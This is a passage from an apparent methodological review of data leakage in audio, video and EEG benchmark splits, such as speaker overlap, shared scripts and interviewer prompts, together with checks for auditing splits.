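| XLS-R, frozen, adversarial | 59.38 | 67.09 | 6.16 |
| XLS-R, fine-tuned | 58.68 | 66.99 | 4.62 |
| XLS-R, fine-tuned, adversarial | 54.76 | 54.76 | 10.36 |
| SLS, frozen | 64.47 | 76.26 | 96.22 |
| SLS, frozen, adversarial | 55.90 | 79.55 | 89.36 |
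| SLS, fine-tuned | 70.31 | 98.31 | 94.96 |
| SLS, fine-tuned, adversarial | 66.57 | 96.49 | 88.66 |

The fine-tuned Wav2Vec model classified 97.65 per cent of the test clips correctly after training on other clips of the same speakers, and 58.74 per cent of the same test clips after training only on different speakers. Yeh and colleagues cite published systems with accuracies of 93.9 and 96.5 per cent and name speaker overlap as a main cause of such figures. They did not rerun those systems, but their own best accuracy on new speakers was 70.31 per cent.

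One row has identical scores in both conditions. The fine-tuned adversarial XLS-R system has an accuracy of 54.76 per cent and an F1 of 0.7077 with and without overlap. This is what a system would score if it gave the same answer for every clip. Let $p$ be the share of clips for which that answer is correct. Then $TP = p$, $FP = 1-p$ and $FN = 0$ as fractions of the test set, and the F1 of that class is

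$$F1 = \frac{2p}{2p + (1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

For $p = 0.5476$ this comes to 0.7077, which matches the published value to four decimals. A system can therefore probably score 54.76 per cent on this test set without using the recordings. On new speakers, the frozen Wav2Vec model scored slightly below that, and the fine-tuned one scored only four points above it.

The calculation also casts doubt on the paper's column labeled macro-F1. With two classes, macro-F1 cannot be higher than accuracy, but the reported value is higher in six of the 24 results. Some entries probably give the F1 of a single class, so the accuracies are more reliable.

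The 38 test people come from a single random draw, and the paper reports one score per condition, with no spread over seeds. If the constant-answer reading is right, clips from depressed people make up either 45 or 55 per cent of the test set, although only 30 per cent of the participants are depressed, so the draw was probably not typical. Because the clips are so strongly grouped by person, the standard error on the 714 test clips is about 5.8 points, which is too large to distinguish 58.74 per cent from the constant answer. The 39-point gap between the two conditions is much too large to come from the draw alone, but a different 38 people could easily give a gap of 30 or 45.

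The experiment also can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the session. Both halves of a person's clips come from one interview, so they share a microphone, room and mood, and a model could use any of these to match a test clip with a training clip.

### Identity in the embedding is not enough

A simple model of recall can be checked against these figures. Yeh and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their table contains everything it needs. Suppose that the system recognises the speaker of a share $s$ of the test clips and recalls the correct label for all of them, since the label never changes within an interview. On the remaining clips it does as well as it would on strangers, with accuracy $a$. Then

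$$\text{accuracy with overlap} = s + (1-s)\,a$$

For the fine-tuned Wav2Vec model, $s$ is 0.9095 and $a$ is 0.5874, so the formula predicts an accuracy of 96.3 per cent, compared with an observed 97.65 per cent. For the fine-tuned SLS model, it predicts 98.5 per cent, compared with an observed 98.31 per cent. With the adversarial component, it predicts 96.2 per cent, compared with an observed 96.49 per cent.

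The formula does not fit the frozen models. With the frozen Wav2Vec encoder, a classifier identifies the speaker even more reliably, in 95.94 per cent of clips, so the formula predicts an accuracy of 98.1 per cent, but the observed accuracy is 76.75 per cent. The predictions for the other three frozen Wav2Vec and SLS systems are also 16 to 22 points too high.

The likely reason is that classifying depression is harder than classifying speakers. A speaker classifier can use separate weights for each person. A depression classifier on a frozen encoder has only a single layer with a yes-or-no output, so it must separate all the depressed people's clips from all the healthy people's with one flat boundary through the embedding space. The encoder does not arrange voices by diagnosis, so some people end up on the wrong side. Fine-tuning removes this constraint because it can change the encoder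 until each person's clips fall on the side that matches their label. Testing whether embeddings contain speaker identity therefore only partly shows whether a model uses it.

The formula can also predict too low a score. It gives 87.7 per cent for the fine-tuned Wav2Vec model with the adversarial component, but the observed score is 94.78 per cent. A system can misidentify the speaker and still produce the right label, for example by confusing two healthy people.

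The XLS-R systems could hardly identify speakers, and overlap raised their accuracy at detecting depression by at most eight points. Yeh and colleagues take this as further evidence that high scores require information about speaker identity. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the systems may simply have been trained badly. They detected depression poorly with or without overlap, and one seems to have learned nothing.

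Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026) also found large gains from speaker overlap with a frozen encoder. In *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, they used logistic regression on top of WavLM, a pretrained speech encoder, and tested it on E-DAIC, an extended version of DAIC-WOZ, and MODMA, a Mandarin dataset. Letting clips of the same speaker fall on both sides of the split raised the F1 for the depressed class from 0.481 to 0.747 on E-DAIC and from 0.628 to 0.856 on MODMA. A milder leak, rescaling the features with averages that included the test data, left the scores unchanged to three decimal places.

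Some of the rise that Pattanayak and colleagues attribute entirely to speaker identity must come from overlapping audio. They cut the recordings into three-second windows that overlap by half, so a random split puts pieces of the same audio in both parts of the split. Their speaker-independent test sets contain 23 people for E-DAIC and 10 for MODMA, and they used a single seed. The direction of the effect agrees with the result on DAIC-WOZ, but its exact size on each dataset is uncertain.

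### Training a model to ignore the speaker

If identity is the problem, a natural idea is to remove it from the embedding. The adversarial component in the experiment on DAIC-WOZ, a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), attempts this in three steps:

1. A second classifier receives the same embedding as the depression classifier and learns to name the speaker.
2. Its errors produce a correction, or gradient, which would normally change the rest of the network so that naming the speaker becomes easier.
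3. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of this correction on its way back, so the network changes in the direction that makes naming the speaker harder.

After training, the fine-tuned Wav2Vec model's embedding could still be used to identify speakers, though ideally it would have supported only diagnosis. Speaker identification fell from 90.95 to 67.25 per cent, still about 25 times the rate expected from guessing. Diagnostic accuracy with speaker overlap fell by less than three points, to 94.78 per cent.

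On new speakers, the adversarial component raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points in three of the six comparisons and lowered it by 4 to 9 points in the other three. With only 38 test speakers, differences of this size mean little. Yeh and colleagues conclude that signs of depression and signs of identity are closely entangled in current speech models. A simpler explanation would also fit their results. The adversarial component may have been too weak to remove identity, in which case nobody has yet seen how these models would perform without identity information. Either way, an organiser can't repair a leaky split by asking teams to train adversarially.

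### Acted emotions: the CREMA-D corrections

CREMA-D contains 7,442 short audio-visual clips in which 91 actors speak 12 sentences in six emotional states. Its public repository includes a request to keep training and test actors separate but no split that does so. Researchers who develop methods for combining sound and video commonly use a split of 6,698 training and 744 test clips that does not separate the actors. The average actor has about 74 training clips, so nearly every test clip shows an actor who also appears in the training data. The split also has no validation set, which makes researchers more likely to select models on the test set.

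Many of these methods, including DGL and ARL, address a common problem in which the network learns from the easier of two signals and neglects the other. *Fusion or Confusion?* (Rheude, Eils and Wild, 2025), a comparison of 19 multimodal methods, retested DGL and ARL using their official code, with two changes. It split the actors 60/20/20 into separate training, validation and test groups, and it chose the training checkpoint on the validation set instead of the test set. The accuracy of DGL fell from 77.48 to 67.3 per cent, and that of ARL from 76.61 to 65.9 per cent.

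This correction addressed both speaker overlap and selection on the test set, so it does not show how much each contributed to the drops of ten and eleven points. If the original runs used the usual split, the training data also shrank from 90 to 60 per cent of the clips, which would lower the scores a little even without leakage.

Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, compared six such methods on the customary kind of split and on one that separates the actors:

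| Method | Accuracy, actors separate | Accuracy, actors overlap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUG | 65.0 | 80.9 | 15.9 |
| LFM | 63.2 | 80.1 | 16.9 |
| ReconBoost | 61.7 | 75.4 | 13.7 |
| MMPareto | 61.2 | 69.1 | 7.9 |
| InfoReg | 59.7 | 69.0 | 9.3 |
| OGM | 56.7 | 63.4 | 6.7 |

If the two columns used the same procedure for choosing checkpoints, these differences measure the effect of overlap alone. They suggest that overlap can account for most or all of the drop in DGL's and ARL's scores. The networks here were randomly initialized, so a model can score higher on actors it saw in training even without a pretrained encoder.

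The methods with the highest scores lost the most when actors no longer overlapped. AUG led OGM by 17.5 points with overlap and by 8.3 without it, so about half of its lead depended on the overlap. A method that fits its training data more closely probably also learns more about the individuals in it. The order of the six methods stayed the same, though, so the leaky split was still enough to tell which was best.

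### What happened to the ranking of AUG

AUG, the method at the top of that table, comes from *Rethinking Multimodal Learning from the Perspective of Mitigating Classification Ability Disproportion* (Jiang, Huang and Yang, 2025), which NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, accepted for an oral presentation. During training, AUG monitors which signal is lagging and adds small classifiers for that signal, each trained on what the earlier ones got wrong. On the customary CREMA-D split, it reached 85.15 per cent, against 79.43 for MLA, an earlier method, and about 65 for plain fusion of sound and video.

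Jiang and colleagues used that split to compare their results with earlier papers, but their appendix also reports a test with separate actors, 63 for training and 14 each for validation and testing. AUG still came first, with 76.39 per cent. MLA scored 74.21 and plain fusion 61.53, so AUG's lead over MLA shrank from 5.7 points to 2.2. Something besides the split may also have changed between the two tests, because a video-only model's score rose from 45.83 to 53.66 per cent with unfamiliar actors, and there is no obvious reason why new faces should be easier.

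Rheude and colleagues ranked the methods differently. They rewrote AUG in their own framework, tuned its settings and tested it using five-fold cross-validation, with no actor in both the training and test data. Its accuracy was 61.05 per cent, about the same as that of a sound-only model (60.81). Their own simple baseline, which encodes each signal separately and combines them in a standard transformer network, reached 67.23. The standard deviations across folds were about three points. AUG improved what the network learned from the video, as intended, but this did not raise the combined accuracy.

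Speaker overlap alone probably does not explain this reversal. AUG remained ahead of its rivals in both of the other tests with separate actors, and fell behind only when Rheude and colleagues also changed the code, the tuning and the competitor. They report that the ranking did not change when they searched the full range of settings for AUG with its original type of classifier, or when they separately tried another training algorithm. These checks matter because they began tuning from settings that suited their own baseline, which could have favoured it. A simpler method also beat AUG in Burenko and Vetrov's tests, where one audio network and one video network, trained separately and averaged, scored 71.1 per cent against AUG's 65.0.

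Without overlap, AUG has an accuracy of 76.39, 65.0 or 61.05 per cent, depending on who ran it. These differences are about as large as the effect of the overlap. Each team held out different actors and made its own choices about tuning and video input, so speaker-independent scores from different papers do not show which method is better. An official split would remove the variation caused by holding out different actors. Without one, authors can publish their own splits, as *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) does by listing the actor numbers for five folds with similar distributions of age, sex, race and ethnicity.

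Rheude and colleagues do not object to also reporting a score on the old split for continuity, as long as the conclusions rest on a sound split. Even a sound split prevents speaker overlap only within the data that the researchers handle themselves. According to *Oracle Complementarity Is Not Realizable Complementarity in Frozen-Encoder Audio-Visual Emotion Recognition* (2026), the emotion2vec+ speech encoder was developed from a model whose training data included CREMA-D, so the actors in a new test set may already have influenced the encoder.

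### Warnings from 2017 and 2018

Researchers had measured the effect on multimodal data years before these corrections. Cambria, Hazarika and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, complained that most studies in the field had the same speakers in training and test data. They tested a system on IEMOCAP, 12 hours of acted conversations with ten speakers, and on MOSI, 93 English review videos by 89 people. On IEMOCAP they held out one speaker at a time, and on MOSI one fifth of the speakers. Poria, Majumder and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, published the results side by side:

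| Signals used | IEMOCAP, overlap | IEMOCAP, no overlap | MOSI, overlap | MOSI, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 66.20 | 51.52 | 64.00 | 57.14 |
| Video | 60.30 | 41.79 | 62.11 | 58.46 |
| Text | 67.90 | 65.13 | 78.00 | 75.16 |
| Audio and video | 73.90 | 52.15 | 66.65 | 62.40 |
| All three | 81.70 | 71.59 | 78.80 | 76.66 |

The 2017 paper reports the speaker-independent figures as macro F-scores and the 2018 paper reports the same figures as accuracies, so it is unclear which they are. Either way, overlap raised IEMOCAP scores by 18.5 points for video and 14.7 for audio but only 2.8 for text. One would expect this if the model was learning faces and voices, since a transcript contains much less that identifies the speaker. The effect may be smaller on MOSI because each speaker contributes about 25 clips, compared with about 550 in IEMOCAP.

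Speaker overlap also inflated the apparent benefit of combining signals, which is often what a multimodal paper sets out to show. On IEMOCAP, adding video to audio raised the score by 7.7 points with overlap and 0.6 without. Adding both to text raised it by 13.8 points with overlap and 6.5 without. A researcher using only the split with overlap would have concluded that video helps a lot in recognising emotion, when most of the gain came from recognising the ten actors.

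### When the system will know its users

A defender of overlapping splits can argue that a phone belongs to one person and a clinic sees the same patients again, so testing on speakers absent from the training data underestimates how well a system would perform in those settings.

This argument is fair for some data, but it doesn't justify the 97.65 per cent score on DAIC-WOZ. Yeh and colleagues call their overlapping condition "repeated diagnosis", and in practice a clinic repeats a diagnosis to find out whether the patient's state has changed. In DAIC-WOZ it can't change, because each person has one interview and one label. Suppose a clinic sees 100 returning patients, 20 of whom have become depressed or recovered since their last visit. A system that recognises each voice and repeats the old diagnosis is right for 80 patients and wrong for the 20 whose changes the visit was meant to detect.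 The same system would score 100 per cent on DAIC-WOZ with speaker overlap.

When a shared task tests on later sessions from patients in the training data, a model can score well by recognising each patient and repeating their last label. The test exposes this only if some patients' labels have changed between sessions. The organisers should publish the score of a baseline that repeats each patient's last label, and report accuracy separately for patients whose label changed.

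The argument for speaker overlap is stronger with acted emotions, because the label varies within each person and it is useful for a model to learn what someone's angry face looks like. But the customary CREMA-D split is realistic only for a product whose users have each supplied about 74 labelled recordings across six emotions, which hardly any real user would do. The two minutes of labelled speech per person in the MuSe-Personalisation task are more plausible. A team that wants to claim the benefit of familiarity can measure it in the same way, by training first without the test speakers and then adding a few labelled clips from each.

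## Sessions, scripts and interviewers: overlap that remains when speakers are separated

Even when a split separates the speakers, recordings of different people can share a session, a script or an interviewer. The acted conversations in IEMOCAP, for example, come from five sessions with two actors each. When Cambria and colleagues held out one speaker at a time, the training data still included the other actor from the same session, recorded in the same room and acting in the same scenes. Holding out both actors removes that overlap, but the scripts still recur because actors in other sessions performed them too.

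### Windows cut from one recording

Researchers often cut a long recording into overlapping windows to get more training examples. Suppose each window lasts ten seconds and a new one begins every five. Every window except the first and the last then shares its first half with the window before it and its second half with the window after it. If a researcher sends each window at random to training (80 per cent) or test (20 per cent), both neighbours of a test window land in the test data with probability 0.2 × 0.2, so

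$$P(\text{at least one neighbour in training}) = 1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$$

Both neighbours are in training with probability 0.8², or 64 per cent, in which case the model has trained on every moment of the test window. On average, it has trained on 80 per cent of the signal in each inner test window.

Denser windows make this worse. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) gives the general rule that consecutive windows of $L$ samples, starting $s$ samples apart, share $(L-s)/L$ of their samples, which is 99.86 per cent for a length of 700 and a step of 1. When the researchers raised the step from 2 to 20 and changed nothing else, the median score on a random split fell by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell by 0.256 when they raised the step from 2 to 100. Leakage probably does not account for all of that larger drop, since a step of 100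 also yields only a fiftieth as many training windows as a step of 2.

Windows that share no samples can still resemble each other. This matters a great deal for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) explains that trials recorded close together share slow drifts, fluctuations in the contact between electrode and skin, and the brain's background state. It recommends splitting data along the boundaries of sessions, blocks or people.

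*Multimodal EEG-IMU Fusion for Motor Assessment* (2026) tests a system that assesses movement from EEG and motion sensors. Its four-second windows do not overlap, but windows from one recording can fall in different folds. The paper argues that avoiding overlap and rescaling each recording separately both limit leakage. Neither step removes drift within a recording, though, and if all windows from a recording have the same label, a model can predict that label just by recognising the recording.

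### Decoding attention from brain signals

A person hearing two voices at once can follow one and ignore the other, and a hearing aid that could detect the followed voice from EEG could amplify it. In the usual experiment, a researcher plays two stories at once and tells the listener which to follow for the whole trial, which lasts from under a minute to several minutes. Every EEG window from a trial therefore has the same label.

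Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *CoupleFlow*, measured what happens when windows from one trial fall on both sides of a split. They trained two of their own earlier decoders, with one model per listener, on five-second windows that overlapped by half. They tested each decoder with windows randomly assigned to five folds, and again with whole trials held out. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, where chance is 50.

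| Recordings | Decoder | Random windows | Whole trials held out | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KU Leuven, 16 listeners | Flow | 86.4 | 55.9 | 30.5 |
| KU Leuven, 16 listeners | Envelope | 76.1 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| DTU, 18 listeners | Flow | 83.6 | 56.2 | 27.4 |
| DTU, 18 listeners | Envelope | 74.4 | 57.7 | 16.7 |
| NJU, 21 listeners | Flow | 86.0 | 54.5 | 31.5 |
| NJU, 21 listeners | Envelope | 70.1 | 50.7 | 19.4 |

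Alavi and Williamson tried every plausible alignment of the NJU recordings and found none in which the EEG followed the audio, so they conclude that nobody can decode speech tracking from that release. The flow decoder still scored 86.0 per cent on the same data with random windows.

Holding out a continuous stretch of each trial does not solve the problem either. Several recent systems predict only whether the attended voice is on the left or the right, and their developers test on the last tenth of each trial, so few if any test windows share signal with a training window. Alavi and Williamson ran one of these systems, ListenNet, on one-second windows from a dataset with 255 electrodes. It scored 98.6 per cent with this split and 47.1 per cent on trials with unfamiliar speech. On another dataset, with 44 older listeners, its accuracy fell only from 88.6 to 70.5 per cent. The remaining accuracy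 may come from a brain response to spatial attention, or from listeners' eyes turning towards the voice.

Holding out whole trials can still leave the same speech in the training and test sets, because most of these datasets play the same stories to every listener. The file names do not reliably identify the stories, so Alavi and Williamson compared the loudness curves of all trials, linked those that matched, and put all trials connected by these links into one group. The 320 KU Leuven trials formed only four groups. They then retrained four decoders on folds that held out whole trials and on folds that held out whole groups. Shared stories changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +2.0 points. Their new decoder gained the most, scoring 74.8 per cent on KU Leuven with shared stories and 72.8 per cent without, though part of that gain may come from training on four pairs of stories instead of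 three.

They conclude that shared trials inflate accuracy but shared stories barely do. However, the two measurements come from different decoders, and they designed the new one so that it cannot choose a voice from the audio alone. A system that memorised audio might gain more from familiar stories. The table contains some evidence against this, since the old flow decoder reached only 55.9 per cent on the KU Leuven test that held out whole trials but still repeated stories.

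Grouping by story can also make a test impossible. In the KU Leuven dataset, each listener attends to the same side in every trial of a held-out group, so the group cannot be used to test a left-or-right classifier. In the AV-GC dataset, all trials formed one component, so Alavi and Williamson had to exclude the dataset.

A few weeks earlier, the same two researchers had published *NEUROTOKEN* (2026), in which they reran five published left-or-right classifiers on four KU Leuven listeners. Accuracy fell by 17 to 45 points when they held out trials and fitted the preprocessing on training data only. They wrote that their own results followed the same strict protocol, but they describe a random split of half-overlapping windows, and *CoupleFlow* lists their accuracies of 86.4, 83.6 and 86.0 per cent as inflated by that split. A paper's statement that its split is strict is therefore weak evidence,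 even when the researchers were looking for this leak in other people's work.

Shuffling trials does not always matter this much. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) covers many tasks in functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which estimates brain activity from how blood absorbs light. It evaluated ten models with each person's trials shuffled into five folds, then again with the trials split into five consecutive blocks. Blocking lowered accuracy by about one point on average, mostly in four tasks, and barely changed the models' ranking. The shuffled units were whole trials instead of overlapping windows, and in most tasks the label probably changes from trial to trial, so recognising when a trial was recorded reveals little about its label. Blocking cannot prevent leakage in tasks where the sessions contain different mixes of classes, because the model can still use the session to tell the classes apart.

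### Rooms that differ between patients and controls

Recording conditions can also reveal the label of a speaker who is not in the training data. If a clinic records its patients in one room and the healthy volunteers in another, a new patient's test recording has the same background noise as the training patients' recordings.

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for this in five collections of clinical speech. They trained classifiers on the full recordings, on only the first second, and on only the silence between speech, always with different speakers in training and test. Classifiers trained on silence often did as well as those trained on full recordings. On TORGO, a collection for detecting dysarthria (a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control), classifiers using features from the speech encoder wav2vec 2.0 reached a weighted F1 of 0.90 on silence and 0.87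 on full recordings. Weighted F1 averages the F1 of each class in proportion to its size.

Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. TORGO has 15 speakers, so a 20 per cent test set contains about three. In the depression interviews of E-DAIC, 209 of 275 people are not depressed. Always answering "not depressed" gives an F1 of 0.86 for that class and 0 for the other, for a weighted F1 of 0.66. With one standard set of acoustic features, the classifier scored 0.66 on full recordings and 0.67 on silence. It may have learned nothing from either, in which case the similar scores are not evidence of a shortcut. The wav2vec scores, 0.74 for all three inputs, are somewhat above 0.66.

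UCLASS, a set of recordings of people who stutter, provides more direct evidence. Jouaiti and Ma trained a classifier to tell whether a recording came from a clinic or from University College London, and it scored 0.89 using only the silent parts, so the room can be detected without any speech. How much this inflates a diagnostic score depends on whether patients and controls were recorded in the same rooms.

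### Duplicates and shared setups in SoundDesc

An archive can contain the same recording twice under different names. Weck and Serra (2023), in *Data Leakage in Cross-Modal Retrieval Training*, noticed repeated items in SoundDesc, a collection of 32,979 BBC sound effects with descriptions. The task is to find the recording that matches a written description. The main measure, R@1, is the percentage of descriptions for which the system ranks that recording first.

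Weck and Serra used acoustic fingerprinting software to find 3,601 matching pairs of recordings, including reprocessed copies and excerpts of longer recordings. Of the 23,085 training files, 1,388 had a duplicate in the validation or test data. Removing these files lowered R@1 on the unchanged test set from 31.3 to 26.6. To measure the effect of having less training data, they removed the same number of files at random three times, which left R@1 at about 30. Duplicates therefore account for roughly 3.5 of the 4.7 points lost. On the 648 test items with a duplicate, removing the matching training files lowered R@1 from 52.2 to 21.6.

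They then drew two new splits. The "clean" split keeps duplicates together, and their own system scored 28.0 on it. The "group-filtered" split also keeps together recordings of the same topic by the same recordist on the same day, because calls of one animal from one afternoon share background noise and loudness. The same system scored 20.8 on this split.

Weck and Serra suggest that models had exploited the shared recording setups, but a harder test set probably also contributes. The group-filtered split keeps all recordings from an afternoon at a camel market in the same part, so a model tested on them must match each description of a camel's call to the right recording among many similar ones. The clean split spreads these recordings across parts, which leaves fewer similar items in the test set. To separate the two effects, one could test models trained with and without the related recordings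 on the same test set, as Weck and Serra did for duplicates.

### Scripts

Actors in many emotional speech collections read the same sentences, and a model can learn the sentences instead of the emotion. The risk depends on how the collection pairs sentences with labels. In CREMA-D, the same sentences recur in several emotions, so the sentence is a weak clue to the emotion. In JTES, a Japanese collection, 100 speakers read 200 sentences, each assigned to one of four emotions. A lookup table from sentence to emotion would correctly label every test clip whose sentence occurs in training.

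Atmaja and Sasou (2022), in *Effect of different splitting criteria on the performance of speech emotion recognition*, compared four ways of splitting JTES. For each split, they trained a small network on statistics of the sound alone, using 14,400 clips for training and 400 for testing.

| What the split keeps apart | Accuracy in per cent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.40 |
| Speakers | 86.64 |
| Speakers and sentences | 70.65 |
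| Sentences | 62.35 |

Separating the speakers lowered the score by less than three points, while separating the sentences lowered it by 27. Evidently, a network without access to the words can still identify a sentence well enough from its sound. Separating only the sentences gave a lower score than separating both speakers and sentences, although the stricter split should be harder. Atmaja and Sasou suggest that the model learns more under the stricter split, and leave the question to future work.

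A simpler explanation lies in the test sets. For the new-sentence test, Atmaja and Sasou held out one sentence per emotion, read by all 100 speakers, so the lowest score comes from 400 clips of only four sentences. If one of those sentences sounds unlike the others of its emotion, a quarter of the test set is affected. The stricter split trains on 90 speakers and 40 sentences per emotion, and its 400 test clips fit the remaining ten speakers and ten sentences per emotion, or 40 sentences in all. (A diagram in the paper gives two speakers and one sentence, which would make only eight clips.) The standard errors of less than one point do not capture the effect of which sentences were held out, because every repetition used the same test clips.

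A shared task with separate speakers had the same problem. The 2014 ComParE challenge included CLSE, in which people judge whether sentences make sense while memorising letters, and systems must estimate from the voice whether the mental load is low, medium or high. For *Beyond the Labels* (2024), Pešán, Kesiraju and colleagues transcribed the recordings with speech recognition, grouped the transcripts and found 81 distinct sentences. They built a lookup table that gives each sentence its most frequent load level in the training data. They also obtained the winning system's setup from its developers and trained a newer system on HuBERT, a pretrained speech encoder. They then redrew the split so that no sentence appeared in more than one part. Scores are the share of correct answers averaged over the three classes, and guessing gives 0.33.

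| System | Original validation set | Original test set | Test set with new sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 2014 winner, rerun | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| HuBERT | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

On the original validation set, the lookup table beat both HuBERT and the 2014 winner without using any audio. HuBERT's ten-point lead over the 2014 winner on the test set shrank to one point with new sentences, so most of the apparent progress since 2014 may have come from recognizing the words better. Both systems still score well above chance on the new split, which suggests that the voice carries some information about load. But the same speakers appear on both sides of the new split, so these scores could be a little high.

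Pešán and colleagues labelled each IEMOCAP utterance with the most common emotion of its script or improvised scenario. This scored 0.62 on four emotions, where guessing gives 0.25. Published systems that use the audio reach 0.67 to 0.71.

A good score from a transcript involves leakage when the model has already trained on the test script, but not otherwise, since angry people do choose angry words and a real product could use them. *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features* (2024) compares random folds, folds by speaker, and folds that separate both speakers and scripts on IEMOCAP. Text systems got misleadingly high scores on the first two. The audio system scored higher on random folds, but its scores on the other two were about the same. JTES gave the opposite result for audio, perhaps because its short sentences each have a fixed emotion,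 whereas the emotion changes from line to line in an IEMOCAP script.

Newer papers handle scripts inconsistently. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) reports 74.0 per cent accuracy for a model trained on scripted speech and 61.8 per cent for one trained on improvised speech. It suggests that fixed sentences make the labels more consistent. Recognising familiar sentences would also raise the scripted score, and this comparison does not separate the two effects. *AudioFM* (2026) separates the actors in CREMA-D and RAVDESS but not the sentences. For TESS, which has two speakers, it separates the words, but both speakers appear on each side of the split.

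*Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2026) calls a text-independent test impossible on EMO-DB, where all actors speak the same ten sentences. That seems too strong, since a researcher can train on eight sentences and test on the other two. The paper's example is that all speakers pause longer when acting sadness, but a pause that accompanies sadness in every sentence is a cue to the emotion, at least as actors perform it.

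### Interviewers

In a clinical interview, the interviewer's questions depend on the patient's answers. For example, the interviewer asks about treatment if the patient mentions a diagnosis and moves to another topic otherwise. The questions alone can therefore reveal who is depressed.

Ellie, the interviewer in DAIC-WOZ, is an animated character controlled by a person in another room, who chooses from 191 prepared prompts. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained one model on the participants' words and another on the interviewer's, using DAIC-WOZ, E-DAIC (where Ellie is automatic) and ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews. They did this with both Longformer, a language model for long documents, and a graph network (GCN) that works mostly from keywords. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

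| Data | Longformer, participant | Longformer, interviewer | GCN, participant | GCN, interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, five folds | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ, validation | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| E-DAIC, validation | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

On ANDROIDS, Longformer almost perfectly identified the depressed people without seeing anything they said. The DAIC-WOZ results are less clear. Watawana and colleagues picked the best configuration of each model by its validation score, which inflates the validation results. On the 47 test interviews, the interviewer's words helped one design and hurt the other, but a difference of 0.03 on so few interviews is well within chance. On the E-DAIC test set, Longformer did better with the interviewer's words (0.56 against 0.40).

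The graph network also shows which words drive its decisions. On both English datasets, the interviewer-only model relied mainly on three prompts asking how the person copes, whether they still go to therapy, and whether they find it useful. The participant-only model drew on words from the whole interview. *DAIC-WOZ* (2024), an earlier study named after the dataset, found most of the telltale prompts in the later part of the interview, where Ellie asks about mental health.

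ANDROIDS is harder to explain, since its interviewers were told to say as little as possible. They may have known who was a patient and asked patients different questions. The transcripts could also contribute, because Watawana and colleagues had to generate them with speech recognition for ANDROIDS and E-DAIC. One E-DAIC excerpt attributes "Thanks for watching!" to the interviewer, a phrase that such software tends to add when the audio is nearly silent. If the added phrases differ between rooms, even a text model could pick up the recording conditions.

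No split removes this flaw, because the interviewers' habits are the same in the training and test data even when the two share no patient, session or clinic. The link between the therapy question and the label is as strong in the test data as in training, so a model that relies on it keeps its score. The score would fall only if an interviewer asked different questions, and a dataset with one interviewer or one protocol contains no such interviews.

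The prompts will be available in real use too, so one could argue that they are not leakage. This is partly fair for an automatic interviewer, whose follow-up questions can only reflect what the patient has said. But if a model's accuracy comes from those questions, its results do not show that depression can be detected from how people speak. When a clinician chooses the questions, the model's prediction may only reflect what the clinician already suspected, which is of little use to the clinician.

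Organisers can release only the participants' speech, which is what Yeh and colleagues used in their depression experiment, and publish the score of an interviewer-only baseline so that teams know how well the questions alone predict the label. Participants' answers can still reveal what the interviewer asked, as in "yes, I still see my therapist". For new recordings, organisers can have the interviewer ask everyone the same questions in the same order, but this rules out the follow-up questions that a clinician would want to ask.

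## Auditing a released split for leakage

Anyone with a copy of a dataset can look for leakage in its split, and most of the checks take less work than building a system for the task. The table lists them from least to most work. Organisers can run all of them before release, and they usually have participant records that outsiders lack.

| Check | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Match speaker, session and site identifiers across parts | The metadata | People with two identifiers, and anything the metadata leave out |
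| Compare file hashes | The files | Copies that someone cropped or saved again |
| Compare waveforms or images for similarity | Matching software and some computing time | Different recordings of one person |
| Compare voices or faces across parts | A verification model and a person to review the matches | Shared scripts, rooms and equipment |
| Train a probe to predict identity or site from the features | Identity or site labels | Whether a system uses the information |
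| Run a model on one modality, or on input that should be useless | At least one training or test run per input | Speaker overlap, if the speaker is audible only in the useful input |

### Identifiers and file hashes

The cheapest check compares two lists. The auditor lists the speakers in the test part and the speakers in the training part, and counts how many are on both. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, define an overlap ratio for patients and hospitals, and the same formula works for speakers, sessions or any other grouping unit:

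$$\rho = \frac{|G_{\text{test}} \cap G_{\text{train}}|}{|G_{\text{test}}|}$$

$G_{\text{test}}$ and $G_{\text{train}}$ are the sets of groups in the test and training parts, and the bars denote the number of groups in each set. The ratio is 0 if no test group occurs in training and 1 if every test group does. It does not reflect how many clips each group supplies. If 5 of 50 test speakers also occur in training, the ratio is 0.1, but those five may have recorded half the test clips. An auditor should therefore also report the share of test clips that come from overlapping groups.

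Even a simple count of shared speakers can reveal serious overlap. VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, is a standard benchmark for speech recognition. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of the test speakers in the Hugging Face version also appear in the training split.

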